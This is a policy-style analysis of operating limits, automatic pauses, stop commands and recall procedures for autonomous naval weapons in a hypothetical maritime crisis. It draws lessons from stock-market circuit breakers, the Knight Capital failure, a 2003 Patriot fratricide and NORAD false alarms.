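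The cap slows a launcher's response in a real attack. The launcher needs eight authorisations to fire all 16 rounds. If an officer gives the first in advance and each of the others takes 15 seconds, the approvals alone take 105 seconds, and a salvo of missiles may arrive in less than half that time. A cap of two therefore suits a patrol much better than it suits the missile defence of a crewed ship.

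The cap's effect also depends on how the officer handles requests for more engagements. An officer who has not noticed the fault and approves two more each time may let the launcher fire almost as if there were no cap. The officer therefore needs to see what the last two rounds hit before approving the next two.

A commander could also cap the total number of engagements for the whole force, at ten for example. The launchers would then have to share a running count by radio, which jamming could prevent. A simpler method is to give only five launchers permission to fire at any one time, with two engagements each.

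These totals are worst cases, because in most failures some of the launchers would have nothing within range or would never meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. Counting engagements can also make a limit look better than it is. Reducing mistakes from 300 to 100 makes a very large difference in a war. But around the shoal, before anyone has fired, the first mistake may start the war, and a cap of two does nothing to prevent it. Preventing that first mistake requires limits on what the weapon may attack and where.

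### Limits on the weapon

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the ways to control an autonomous weapon into three groups: controls on the weapon itself, on its operating environment, and on human–machine interaction. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, produced the study jointly with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It is mainly about protecting civilians and complying with the law of war, but many of the same controls also make escalation less likely. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues expect most missions to need controls from all three groups. Most operating limits are controls on the weapon itself.

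#### Target type

Software recognises a target by comparing sensor readings, such as heat, speed, radar emissions or shape, with a stored target profile. A narrow profile means the weapon can attack fewer things by mistake. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe that objects are easier to specify than people, because a type of vehicle or missile often has distinctive features. A person's status is harder to detect and can change in a moment, for instance when a soldier surrenders.

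In a crisis, A could restrict automatic fire to incoming missiles and uncrewed craft, so a mistake would be less likely to kill anyone. B's crewed ships could then come close without facing automatic fire. B could also make its uncrewed boats look crewed, perhaps by adding a wheelhouse and a dummy at the helm. Narrow target profiles are generally easier to evade, since an opponent who learns which features the software looks for can hide or change them.

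A profile can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting civilian objects. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had probably selected propane tanks as its target, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. These tanks are common wherever people buy fuel, so a profile that includes them covers many civilian sites. At sea, warships and fishing vessels may carry the same commercial navigation radar, and a weapon that homed on its signal could not tell them apart. A no-strike list of protected places helps with buildings but does much less for boats, because they move.

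Limits can also become outdated while the weapon is on its way. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that an operator has selected, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel up to 10 kilometres in any direction, which gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres. After 10 minutes, the area would be a quarter as large. One remedy is to set a maximum age for the target report, after which the swarm needs a new approval.

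#### Area

An area limit keeps a weapon away from places where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a shipping lane or B's coast. But it also leaves targets outside the area safe from the weapon, so an opponent who works out where the boundary lies can wait just beyond it. The limit also has to cover where the missiles go, because a boat that stays 20 kilometres from B's coast can still hit a harbour there if its missiles fly 40 kilometres.

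Area limits fail mainly because of position errors. Jammed or false satellite signals can give a boat a wrong estimate of its position. Suppose the estimate drifts by 1 kilometre for every hour without a reliable signal, and the boat's permitted area ends 3 kilometres from B's territorial waters. A boat patrolling the edge could enter those waters after three hours while its software still placed it inside the limit. Planners can make the permitted area shrink as the likely error grows, or have the boat stop attacking once the error could exceed the safety margin. Crewed boats can stray too, as in 2016, when a navigation error took American sailors into Iranian waters and Iran detained them. The sailors held their fire when armed Iranian boats approached. An autonomous boat whose software placed it inside its patrol area might have treated the same approach as an attack.

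#### Duration

The longer a weapon operates, the more its surroundings can change. Boulanin and colleagues mention civilians entering the area and soldiers surrendering. In a crisis, the two governments might also agree to separate their fleets. A longer mission also brings more encounters, and the weapon could make a mistake in any of them. Scharre points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces could mean hundreds of such attacks over the millions of encounters in a major campaign.

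In Leys's imagined war in the South China Sea, a submersible sinks a Chinese cruiser after the ceasefire. The cruiser would have survived if the submersible's authority to attack had expired after ten days, four days before the ceasefire. But nobody could have known in advance that ten days was the right limit, and in a longer war the submersible would have become useless while the United States still needed it. A shorter limit reduces the risk of an attack after a ceasefire, but it also makes it easier for an opponent to wait until the limit passes.

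The Department of Defense directive requires testing, training and doctrine to give enough confidence that a weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, the weapon must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". If B is jamming the link, no input can arrive, so the weapon must stop.

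The rule contains no numbers, so someone has to turn an intention such as "keep B away from the shoal" into coordinates and a clock time before anyone can test whether a boat complies. A commander who sets the area far too wide can still satisfy the rule, since the boat will do what the commander intended. The directive also excludes mines, some of which stay live for years. Its wording may change, because the presidential memorandum that ordered an update also requires a yearly review, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

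#### Number of engagements and units

A cap on engagements has to specify whether it counts missiles or targets. Navies sometimes fire two missiles at one target to improve the chance of a hit, so "two engagements" could mean two missiles or four. The cap also relies on software that could fail. Loading fewer missiles is cruder but more dependable. A boat that carries two missiles in a launcher built for eight cannot fire a third, whatever happens to its software. The drawback is that the boat will be of little use in a battle until someone reloads it.

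Using fewer units reduces the worst case proportionally, but militaries buy cheap uncrewed weapons mainly to have large numbers of them. The Straits Times reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said "we need both quality and quantity" when he announced the new command for autonomous systems. A navy that wants large numbers can run different programs on different units. If 25 of the 50 launchers ran one program and 25 ran another, a flaw in either program would affect only half of the launchers.

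That protection is weaker if the two programs share parts or training data. Two teams that train their software on the same photographs of B's ships may well produce programs that make the same mistake. Planners can also miscount if they group vehicles by name instead of by software. A boat and an aircraft that use the same recognition software belong in the same group. Every additional program also needs its own tests and maintenance.

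#### Self-deactivation

Self-deactivation ends a mission when nobody can end it by radio. As early as 1907, the Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. A modern weapon can stop, return to a set place or destroy itself when it leaves its assigned area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions.

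Each of these can go wrong near an opponent. A boat that stops may drift until B captures it and its software. One that returns has to know where it is, and its navigation may be what failed. One that blows itself up beside B's frigate could look like an attack. A weapon that ignores the command to stop, which Scharre compares to a guard dog that no longer obeys, is a problem even if it never fires again, because ships have to keep clear of it.

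The switch-off should not depend on the software it is meant to stop. If the targeting computer also keeps the mission clock, one fault could corrupt both. A separate timer that cuts power to the firing circuit avoids this, but it adds a little hardware and could disarm a working boat in the middle of a fight. A timer that works 98 per cent of the time would still leave, on average, one boat in fifty armed after its time limit.

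### Controls on the surroundings and on supervision

The second group of controls in the SIPRI and ICRC study restricts what the weapon can encounter. On land, forces can put up barriers and warning signs. At sea and in the air, they can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, as they already do around some minefields and air defences. Once civilian craft such as fishing boats are out of the area, a weapon with even a fairly crude target profile is less likely to select a civilian target.

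Such a zone works less well in a crisis over territory. A can ask fishing crews to stay away, but B also claims the shoal and will not accept A's right to close the water around it. B's government might see the announcement as a claim of ownership and send a ship through the zone to reject that claim. The ship would then meet weapons that A had set on the assumption that anything inside was hostile. A can get some of the same benefit with less provocation by keeping its armed boats away from the fishing grounds and the routes B's ships normally use.

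The remaining group covers human–machine interaction, such as watching the weapon, vetoing its choices and switching it off. These controls depend heavily on the communications link between the user and the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues say the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a longer delay makes control less direct. They also warn that a weapon that waits for approval is in effect autonomous if a person approves its choices without scrutiny.

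Supervision can vary over a mission. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on its way to the target area than when it is armed and searching. The operator can then concentrate on the dangerous part, though near the shoal a boat may come close to B's frigate even on the way. An opponent can also disrupt supervision by jamming the link. Where that is likely, Boulanin and colleagues would rely more on restrictions built into the weapon.

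A navy can write that substitution into its orders. For example, the orders might allow a boat with a good link two engagements per authorisation over a wide area. If the link delay passed 10 seconds, the boat would drop to one engagement and a smaller area. If the link failed, the boat would keep only the defensive functions the commander had approved beforehand. Jamming would then make the boat less dangerous to B, but it would also give B an easy way to weaken A's force. That trade-off is usually a good one during a tense patrol, though a commander who expects a battle may not accept it.

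### Changing the limits as tension rises

Limits that suit a quiet patrol can keep a fleet from fighting effectively when it is attacked, so commanders need a way to loosen them. NATO forces use three standard settings, called weapons control statuses, mainly in air defence. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

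Moving from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the default for unknown contacts. Suppose 60 fishing boats are working near the shoal and 10 of them have no working transponder, the device that broadcasts a vessel's identity. Under weapons tight, A's boats leave those ten alone unless something marks them as hostile. Under weapons free, A's boats may attack them simply because they are unidentified. A sailor would probably still recognise a trawler and hold fire, but software might not unless someone had programmed it to treat trawlers as protected.

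"Self-defence" also needs a narrower meaning for an uncrewed boat, because there is no crew to save. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, concludes from the record of existing defensive systems that they need safeguards against firing too early and unintentional escalation. Under weapons hold, A's orders could let the boats shoot down missiles but require an officer's approval before firing at whoever launched them.

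For A's boats, a complete set of rules might look like this:

| Status | What the boats may engage without a further order | Who may order it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Missiles in flight towards A's ships or boats | Any officer on watch | Never, because it is the normal setting |
| Weapons tight | Listed types of B's military craft, once identified as hostile, in a set area | The fleet commander, after B has attacked | After 4 hours |
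| Weapons free | Any craft in a set area not identified as friendly or civilian | The national leadership | After 1 hour |

The ranks and times are illustrative. Junior officers should be able to tighten the limits at once, because tightening them without need usually loses an opportunity, or at worst some boats. Loosening them without need could start a war, so the further an officer wants to loosen them, the more senior the approval should be. Getting approval takes time, and a fleet commander who cannot reach the capital may have to fight under weapons tight. The leadership can prepare for that by approving in advance a looser status for a defined event, such as the sinking of a crewed ship, to take effect only once an officer confirms that the event has happened.

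#### Authority to switch modes

Many weapons can do more on their own than their users allow. According to Tan, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission with a person only supervising. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. That requirement depends partly on procedure, so a new order could lift it without any change to the hardware.

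A switch of this kind can happen mid-mission. Lundgren and Wood imagine armed drones that find enemy positions on a reconnaissance flight and are then switched by their overseers to "reconnaissance and strike" mode. B would see the same aircraft on the same course before and after the switch. The order to change modes is close to an order to open fire, so whoever gives it should have the authority to give both. A technician should not be able to change the mode as a routine setting to keep a drone useful when its link is poor.

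The Pentagon's directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn a system's functions on and off, and an interface that shows which actions the system will take and which the operator must take. Most weapons with an autonomous mode also need approval from senior officials, even if they also have a stricter mode. That approval should set the outer limits, so that a commander in a crisis can choose among the approved settings but cannot add a new type of target when the existing list becomes inconvenient.

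B can also remove A's supervision of a boat on weapons tight by jamming its link. The order that sets the boat's status should therefore specify whether that status still applies without a link.

American doctrine may be moving towards giving AI more freedom in normal operations. The version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if monitoring became the normal arrangement, a commander who ordered a return to normal after a crisis would still leave AI systems free to initiate actions.

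#### Expiry and return

Loosened settings tend to stay loose because A's officers have an urgent reason to relax the limits when B's ships approach, but no equally urgent reason to restore them after the ships leave. An expiry time solves this by restoring the stricter setting unless someone acts to prevent it. Each boat should track the expiry time on its own clock so that the setting reverts even if the boat loses its link.

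The length of the renewal period affects how many decisions officers must make. If each of A's twelve boats needed a separate renewal every 4 hours, officers would have to make 72 decisions a day and would soon approve them without thinking. Renewing the whole group at once takes 6 decisions a day, few enough for someone to ask each time whether the reason for the looser setting still holds. But one careless renewal would then extend the looser setting on all twelve boats.

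Expiry times can also create a new pressure to shoot. If permission to fire ends at midnight and A's commander doubts that the capital will renew it, the commander has a reason to fire just before then. If B learns the schedule, it may wait until just after midnight to act. Deciding on renewal early reduces the pressure to shoot. So does exempting missile defence from the expiry time, because A's ships then stay protected when permission to attack ends. A boat also needs a clear rule for what to do if permission expires during an engagement. For example, the rule could let a missile already in flight continue but forbid further launches.

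Officers also need to know that the return has worked. Each boat should report its status when it changes, and officers should not treat silence as confirmation. If eleven boats report weapons hold and the twelfth does not answer, A has to assume that the twelfth can still attack, and has to keep its own ships and any fishing boats out of that boat's range until someone can reach it.

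## Building in pauses, stops and recall

Each side's operating limits apply only to its own weapons. When two sides' weapons respond to each other, the fight can keep growing even if every response stays within its limits.

### How an exchange grows

Suppose A's and B's boats both automatically answer any attack with 1.2 times the force used against them. After A fires and B answers, A's next volley is 1.44 times its first. Ten of these exchanges multiply the force by about 38. If each exchange takes 2 seconds, that happens in 20 seconds, long before a supervisor who needs a minute can act. If A's first volley was one missile and each of its twelve boats carried eight, A would also run out of missiles after about 20 seconds.

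If both sides reply with 0.8 times the force they met, each exchange leaves 64 per cent of the force before it, and after ten exchanges only about 1 per cent remains. The outcome depends on the product of the two sides' ratios, so one side alone can make a fight die out. If B replies with 1.2 times the force it met, A can end the fight by keeping its own ratio below about 0.83. A pause limits the number of exchanges. If both sides reply at 1.2 and A's boats stop after three exchanges, the force has grown only about threefold, and people have time to find out what started the shooting.

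The model leaves out most of a real fight. Boats miss, sink and run out of ammunition. An opponent may back down after a strong reply, or may overestimate a reply. Missiles can only be fired in whole numbers, and a boat that answers each missile with two doubles the force at every step. Exchanges of 2 seconds are also too fast for missiles fired from several kilometres away, though they are plausible for jamming, close-range gunfire, or software that reacts to a launch without waiting for a hit. A would also have to guess B's ratio. But the timing problem does not depend on the exact figures. Even if both sides replied at a ratio of 1.1, the force would grow about 300-fold in the supervisor's minute.

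### Lessons from the stock market

In stock markets, rival programs have long responded to each other faster than people can. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash of 6 May 2010 in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

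The program sold contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

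The Chicago exchange where the contracts traded then halted trading automatically for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon began to recover, although the selling program kept running until about 2.51 p.m. The pause seems to have broken the loop before anyone had found its cause. A navy would want the same from a pause at sea. One recovery is weak evidence that pauses work, since low prices might have brought buyers back anyway. The official account of the cause is also in dispute. Scharre notes that in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market.

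Another kind of pause made things worse that afternoon. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares had built pauses into their own systems, and the falling prices triggered these pauses at about the same time. Each firm had good reasons to stop and check its data, but together their stopping left the market without most of its buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their level minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

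#### Market-wide halts

In 2010, American exchanges could already halt the whole market under rules dating from 1988. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) gives the history of these rules. On 6 May 2010 the market fell 9 per cent, which was not enough to trigger a halt at the 10 per cent threshold. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2.30 p.m.

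In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds for halting trading when the S&P 500 falls within a day. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, says that a fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Single shares also have price bands, which prevent trades too far above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. In the exchange model, price bands correspond to limits on the size of each step, and halts to limits on the number of steps.

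The 7 per cent trigger stopped the market four times in March 2020. The SEC found that the exchanges promptly halted trading in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds, but had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts. It judged the evidence that the halts calmed the market "not conclusive", though they did not appear to have done harm.

Halts can also cause the panic they are meant to stop. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt. These investors rush to sell as prices approach the trigger, making a halt more likely. Data on American futures trading fitted the model. By contrast, researchers at WFE, a trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. China's experience in January 2016 was worse.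 The market hit the 5 per cent trigger on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished it, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise prices and added to volatility.

#### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had no effective way to stop its software. The SEC described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In July 2012 a technician installed new code on Knight's order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had not used since 2003, and on 1 August the new orders activated it. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete.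 Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which then failed to stop. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the position grow on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to repair the router while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

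### Pausing without a referee

A stock exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel bad trades afterwards. Scharre points out that war has no arbiter to call a "time out". B does not have to stop when A does, and nobody can undo a missile hit. B may also trigger A's pause deliberately. If B learns that A's boats stop after three exchanges of fire, it can provoke three small ones and then launch its main attack. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking", because it exploits a machine's predictable behavior without breaking into its software.

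A can still benefit from a one-sided pause if the pause covers only offensive acts. A's boats would stop attacking B's ships without an officer's order, but their missile defences would stay on. B would gain mainly the time the officer needs to decide. B could gain more by jamming the link to the boats, so A should keep some weapons on the crewed frigate, where an order needs no link. The pause can also help A judge whether B's attacks are deliberate. If B keeps attacking boats that have stopped shooting back, the attack is more likely to be deliberate, although faulty software could do the same.

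This protection is incomplete because missile defences can run out of ammunition, and sinking the boat that is about to fire again is sometimes the best defence. A commander who gives up that option is betting that the fighting began by mistake. That bet is reasonable on a tense patrol but poor in the middle of a declared war, so the national leadership should be able to loosen the trigger when it loosens the other limits.

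A could make the pause harder to exploit by keeping the trigger secret, or by having the software choose at random between two, three and four exchanges, so that B could not time its attack. B would also have no known threshold to rush towards, which matters if navies behave like the investors in the model by Chen and colleagues. But a pause cannot reassure B if B does not know about it, so A could announce that its boats pause automatically without saying after how many exchanges. B may still discover the trigger by provoking the boats and watching them. Random triggers are also harder to test, and they would leave A's own officers less sure what their boats will do.

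### What triggers a pause and who lifts it

An automatic pause needs a trigger that distinguishes a runaway exchange from an ordinary attack. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model of trading halts, told Vereckey that a trigger based on price alone is probably a bad idea and that regulators should look for direct evidence that the market is not working. A count of shots alone has the same weakness, because an ordinary attack also produces a lot of shooting. A's boats could combine the count with other signs of a runaway exchange.

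| Trigger | Fault it could reveal | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three exchanges of fire within a minute | Two programs reacting to each other | A deliberate attack |
| More shots than threats on the boat's own record | A fault in the firing software | Two missiles fired at one target on purpose |
| Several boats report a threat that the frigate's radar cannot find | A recognition error that all the boats share | A real missile below the radar's horizon |
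| Position uncertain by more than the safety margin | A boat about to stray into B's waters | Jamming of satellite signals |

Comparing shots with threats is similar to a check that Knight lacked. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it.

A trigger can be too sensitive, as China's was. If harmless events set it off once every 100 hours a boat operates, twelve boats will produce about three false pauses a day, and officers will soon lift the pauses by habit. A less sensitive trigger with one-fiftieth as many false pauses would produce one about every 17 days, but it would also miss more real faults.

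The navy also has to decide how many boats each pause covers. A suspected software fault should stop attacks by every unit that runs the same software, while a damaged sensor is a reason to pause only the boat that carries it. Pausing too many boats gives B more reason to set off the trigger. But if boats pause one by one for their own reasons, they may leave a gap, as the trading firms did in 2010.

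Trading halts end on a timer. Members of a committee advising the two regulators thought the five-second pause worked well in 2010 but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Boats that restarted on a timer would probably repeat the same exchange, because their rules would not have changed. Only a person should lift the pause, ideally someone who is not under fire and can compare the boats' reports with another source. That person should hold at least the rank needed to loosen the boats' other limits.

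Ending a pause can set off an unintended launch, as it did with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot shot down an allied aircraft, the army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery's radar displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. As Scharre recounts, the operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired at once, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A weapon should therefore come out of a pause in its most restrictive mode, and automatic fire should require a separate order.

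### A stop command that does not depend on the faulty part

An automatic pause covers only the faults its designers foresaw, so people also need a way to stop a weapon for any other reason. Like the switch-off timer, the stop command should bypass the targeting computer. On A's boats, a separate receiver could cut power to the circuit that fires anti-ship missiles. Missile defence would need its own circuit, with its own stop in case the fault is there. Missiles already in the air would keep going unless they had their own receivers.

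A backup channel helps only if it is independent of the main one. If the radio and satellite channels share a power supply, one fault can disable both.

B would like to be able to send the stop command too, so each boat has to check that the command is genuine. That check can wrongly reject a genuine command, for instance because a code has expired. A could require less proof for a stop than for an order to resume, since a false stop on a quiet patrol does little harm and a false order to resume could start a war. In a battle, A could lose its boats to a false stop, so the case for equal proof is stronger.

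People must also be willing to use the command. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A's orders could tell any officer on watch to stop the boats after a single unexplained shot, without waiting for a diagnosis or a senior officer's permission. Knight's failed repair is a good reason to stop the boats before changing their software.

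### When the link fails

A boat that has lost its link cannot receive a stop command. The navy therefore has to decide in advance where the boat will go and what its weapons may do if this happens.

| Behaviour | Missions it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | Patrols with a safe route home | Navigation may have failed too, and B can clear the area by jamming |
| Hold position | Short interruptions in open water | The boat may drift, or B may capture it |
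| Continue | Unarmed surveillance, or the last part of an attack on a target that a person has chosen | Nobody can call the boat off |
| Disarm, then return or hold | Armed patrols before any fighting | B can remove the boat's weapons from the fight by jamming |

Disarming here means disabling anti-ship weapons. A boat escorting a crewed ship should normally keep its missile defence. An attack that continues through jamming still needs a time limit.

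Links often drop for harmless reasons, and a boat that turned for home each time would be of little use. A's boats could stop starting new attacks as soon as the link drops but stay on course for 30 seconds. They could then hold position for ten minutes while they try other channels, and return home if none works. A boat heading towards B's frigate should turn away at once, because B's crew cannot tell a boat that has lost its link from one that is attacking.

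If B jams all twelve boats and they all sail home, the frigate loses its escort. The boats could instead return only as far as the frigate, where a signal lamp or a laser might still reach them. The software should never treat silence as a sign of attack, since bad weather or a broken antenna can also cause it.

A's submersibles are normally out of contact for days, so silence cannot serve as their trigger. CNAS notes that one reason to make a vehicle autonomous is so that it can operate without a reliable link. Operating this way causes little trouble for a submersible on surveillance. An armed one should leave port without permission to attack and receive it only by a later order. It may then miss the order when war begins, and a navy that expects a surprise attack may be unwilling to accept that risk.

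### Recall after a ceasefire

Units that can fight without a communications link are also the hardest to call back, like the submersible that breaks the ceasefire in Leys's scenario. Human forces have had the same problem. CNAS gives the example of the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which the two armies fought because they had not yet heard that their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

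A government should know how long a recall will take before it promises a ceasefire. Suppose A's four submersibles each raise an antenna every 48 hours to receive orders. A cannot guarantee that all four will stop in less than two days. If each has a 5 per cent chance of missing a message, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the four misses the first message. The chance that at least one misses both the first and the second is only 1 per cent, so four days is a much safer promise than two. Raising the antennas every 12 hours would shorten the wait, but it would give B more chances to detect the submersibles.

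These figures assume that the submersibles miss messages independently. If the fighting has destroyed A's transmitter, all four miss every message. A can solve this problem by giving them permission to attack that expires unless A renews it. But B could then disarm the submersibles by destroying A's communications, which gives B a reason to attack those communications early in a crisis. A could lengthen the renewal period to weaken that incentive, but a ceasefire would then take longer to become reliable.

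A recall order needs strong proof that it is genuine, since B could fake a ceasefire message and A might not find out for days. A disarmed submersible still has to get home, and B's ships may attack it on the way unless the two sides have agreed on a route. If A cannot contact one of its submersibles, it can warn B and suggest waters that B's ships should avoid. The warning reveals roughly where the submersible is, and B may suspect a trick. But if the submersible then sinks a ship, B has more reason to believe that A did not order the attack.

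### Drills

Crews and engineers need to practise pauses, stops and recalls on the real fleet. The SEC's 2022 order requires American exchanges to take part in at least one industry-wide test of market halts each year. Trading firms that take part must tell the exchange if they could not process the test messages. After any real halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months.

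A navy could test its boats more often. An officer would send the stop command without warning the watch, at night or while the boats are firing at practice targets, and record how long the slowest boat takes to stop. That time matters more than the average, because one boat that keeps firing can defeat the purpose of stopping the other eleven. In some drills, the crew should jam A's own link or switch off the main stop channel to check whether the backup works. In others, they should practise lifting a pause, the step that failed with the Patriot. The navy should repeat the drills after every software update, because a change elsewhere in the code can disable a stop that used to work, as happened at Knight.

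Drills also carry risks. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A fleet could likewise return to patrol with practice targets still in its software, or with its missile defence switched off. Someone who did not run the drill should therefore check every boat's settings at the end of it. B may also be watching, and could mistake twelve armed boats stopping and restarting together for preparation for an attack, so A should hold these drills well away from the shoal.

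## Acting on warnings that may be false

Besides pausing or recalling their own weapons, commanders must decide how to respond when their sensors indicate that the opponent has begun to attack. Even with excellent sensors, most such warnings may be false. The best-documented false alarms come from nuclear warning systems, but the same reasoning applies to a frigate's radar.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

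Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real odds. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack on average, which the system would very probably detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would therefore be caused by an attack.

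In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day. The same period would then contain about 100 attacks and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be correct about half the time, even though the sensor is no better than before. In both cases an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, but if those odds were very small to begin with, they can still be small after the alarm. The 990 is the 99 per cent chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the 0.1 per cent chance of one on a day without an attack.

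The table shows the chance that an attack is under way after a warning. On a calm day it is 1 per cent. Detecting every attack would hardly change that figure, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 9 per cent. A second sensor can raise it much further, provided that it does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

| What the sensors report | Calm day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1% | 50% |
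| Two fully independent sensors both give an alarm | 91% | 99.9% |
| Both give an alarm, but a shared fault sets off both once in 10,000 days | 9% | 91% |
| One gives an alarm while an independent one is working and silent | 0.01% | 1% |

Suppose independent errors would make two sensors give false alarms on the same day only once in a million days. A shared fault that set off both sensors once in 10,000 days would be a hundred times as common, so it would cause nearly all of their joint false alarms. Engineers would struggle to rule out such a fault, because they would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a joint false alarm to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 days.

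The figures in the crisis column may be too high, because false alarms could also become more common in a crisis. Both sides move forces and test equipment, and an opponent has more reason to jam or deceive the sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the probability that a single alarm in a crisis was caused by an attack would be only 9 per cent.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

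Real warning systems produce alarms far more often than once every 1,000 days. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 occasions in 18 months when American duty officers conferred about a detection that might threaten North America, or about one every four days. Four of the alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders and sets off measures to protect the forces. None was an attack. With the calm-day odds above, about one in 740 alarms that occur at this rate of four in 18 months would mean an attack.

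One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the cause to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. A simulated attack, meant for a test, had entered the live warning system. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, noticed contradictions. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the warning satellites had detected no launches.

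Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, described American bombers and missiles as on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown was closer to the events, though he had a reason to be reassuring. In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from waking Carter when word came that the alarm was false. The Archive dates that call to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980.

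The alarms of 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, false missiles appeared for six seconds, and the only response was a technical investigation, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

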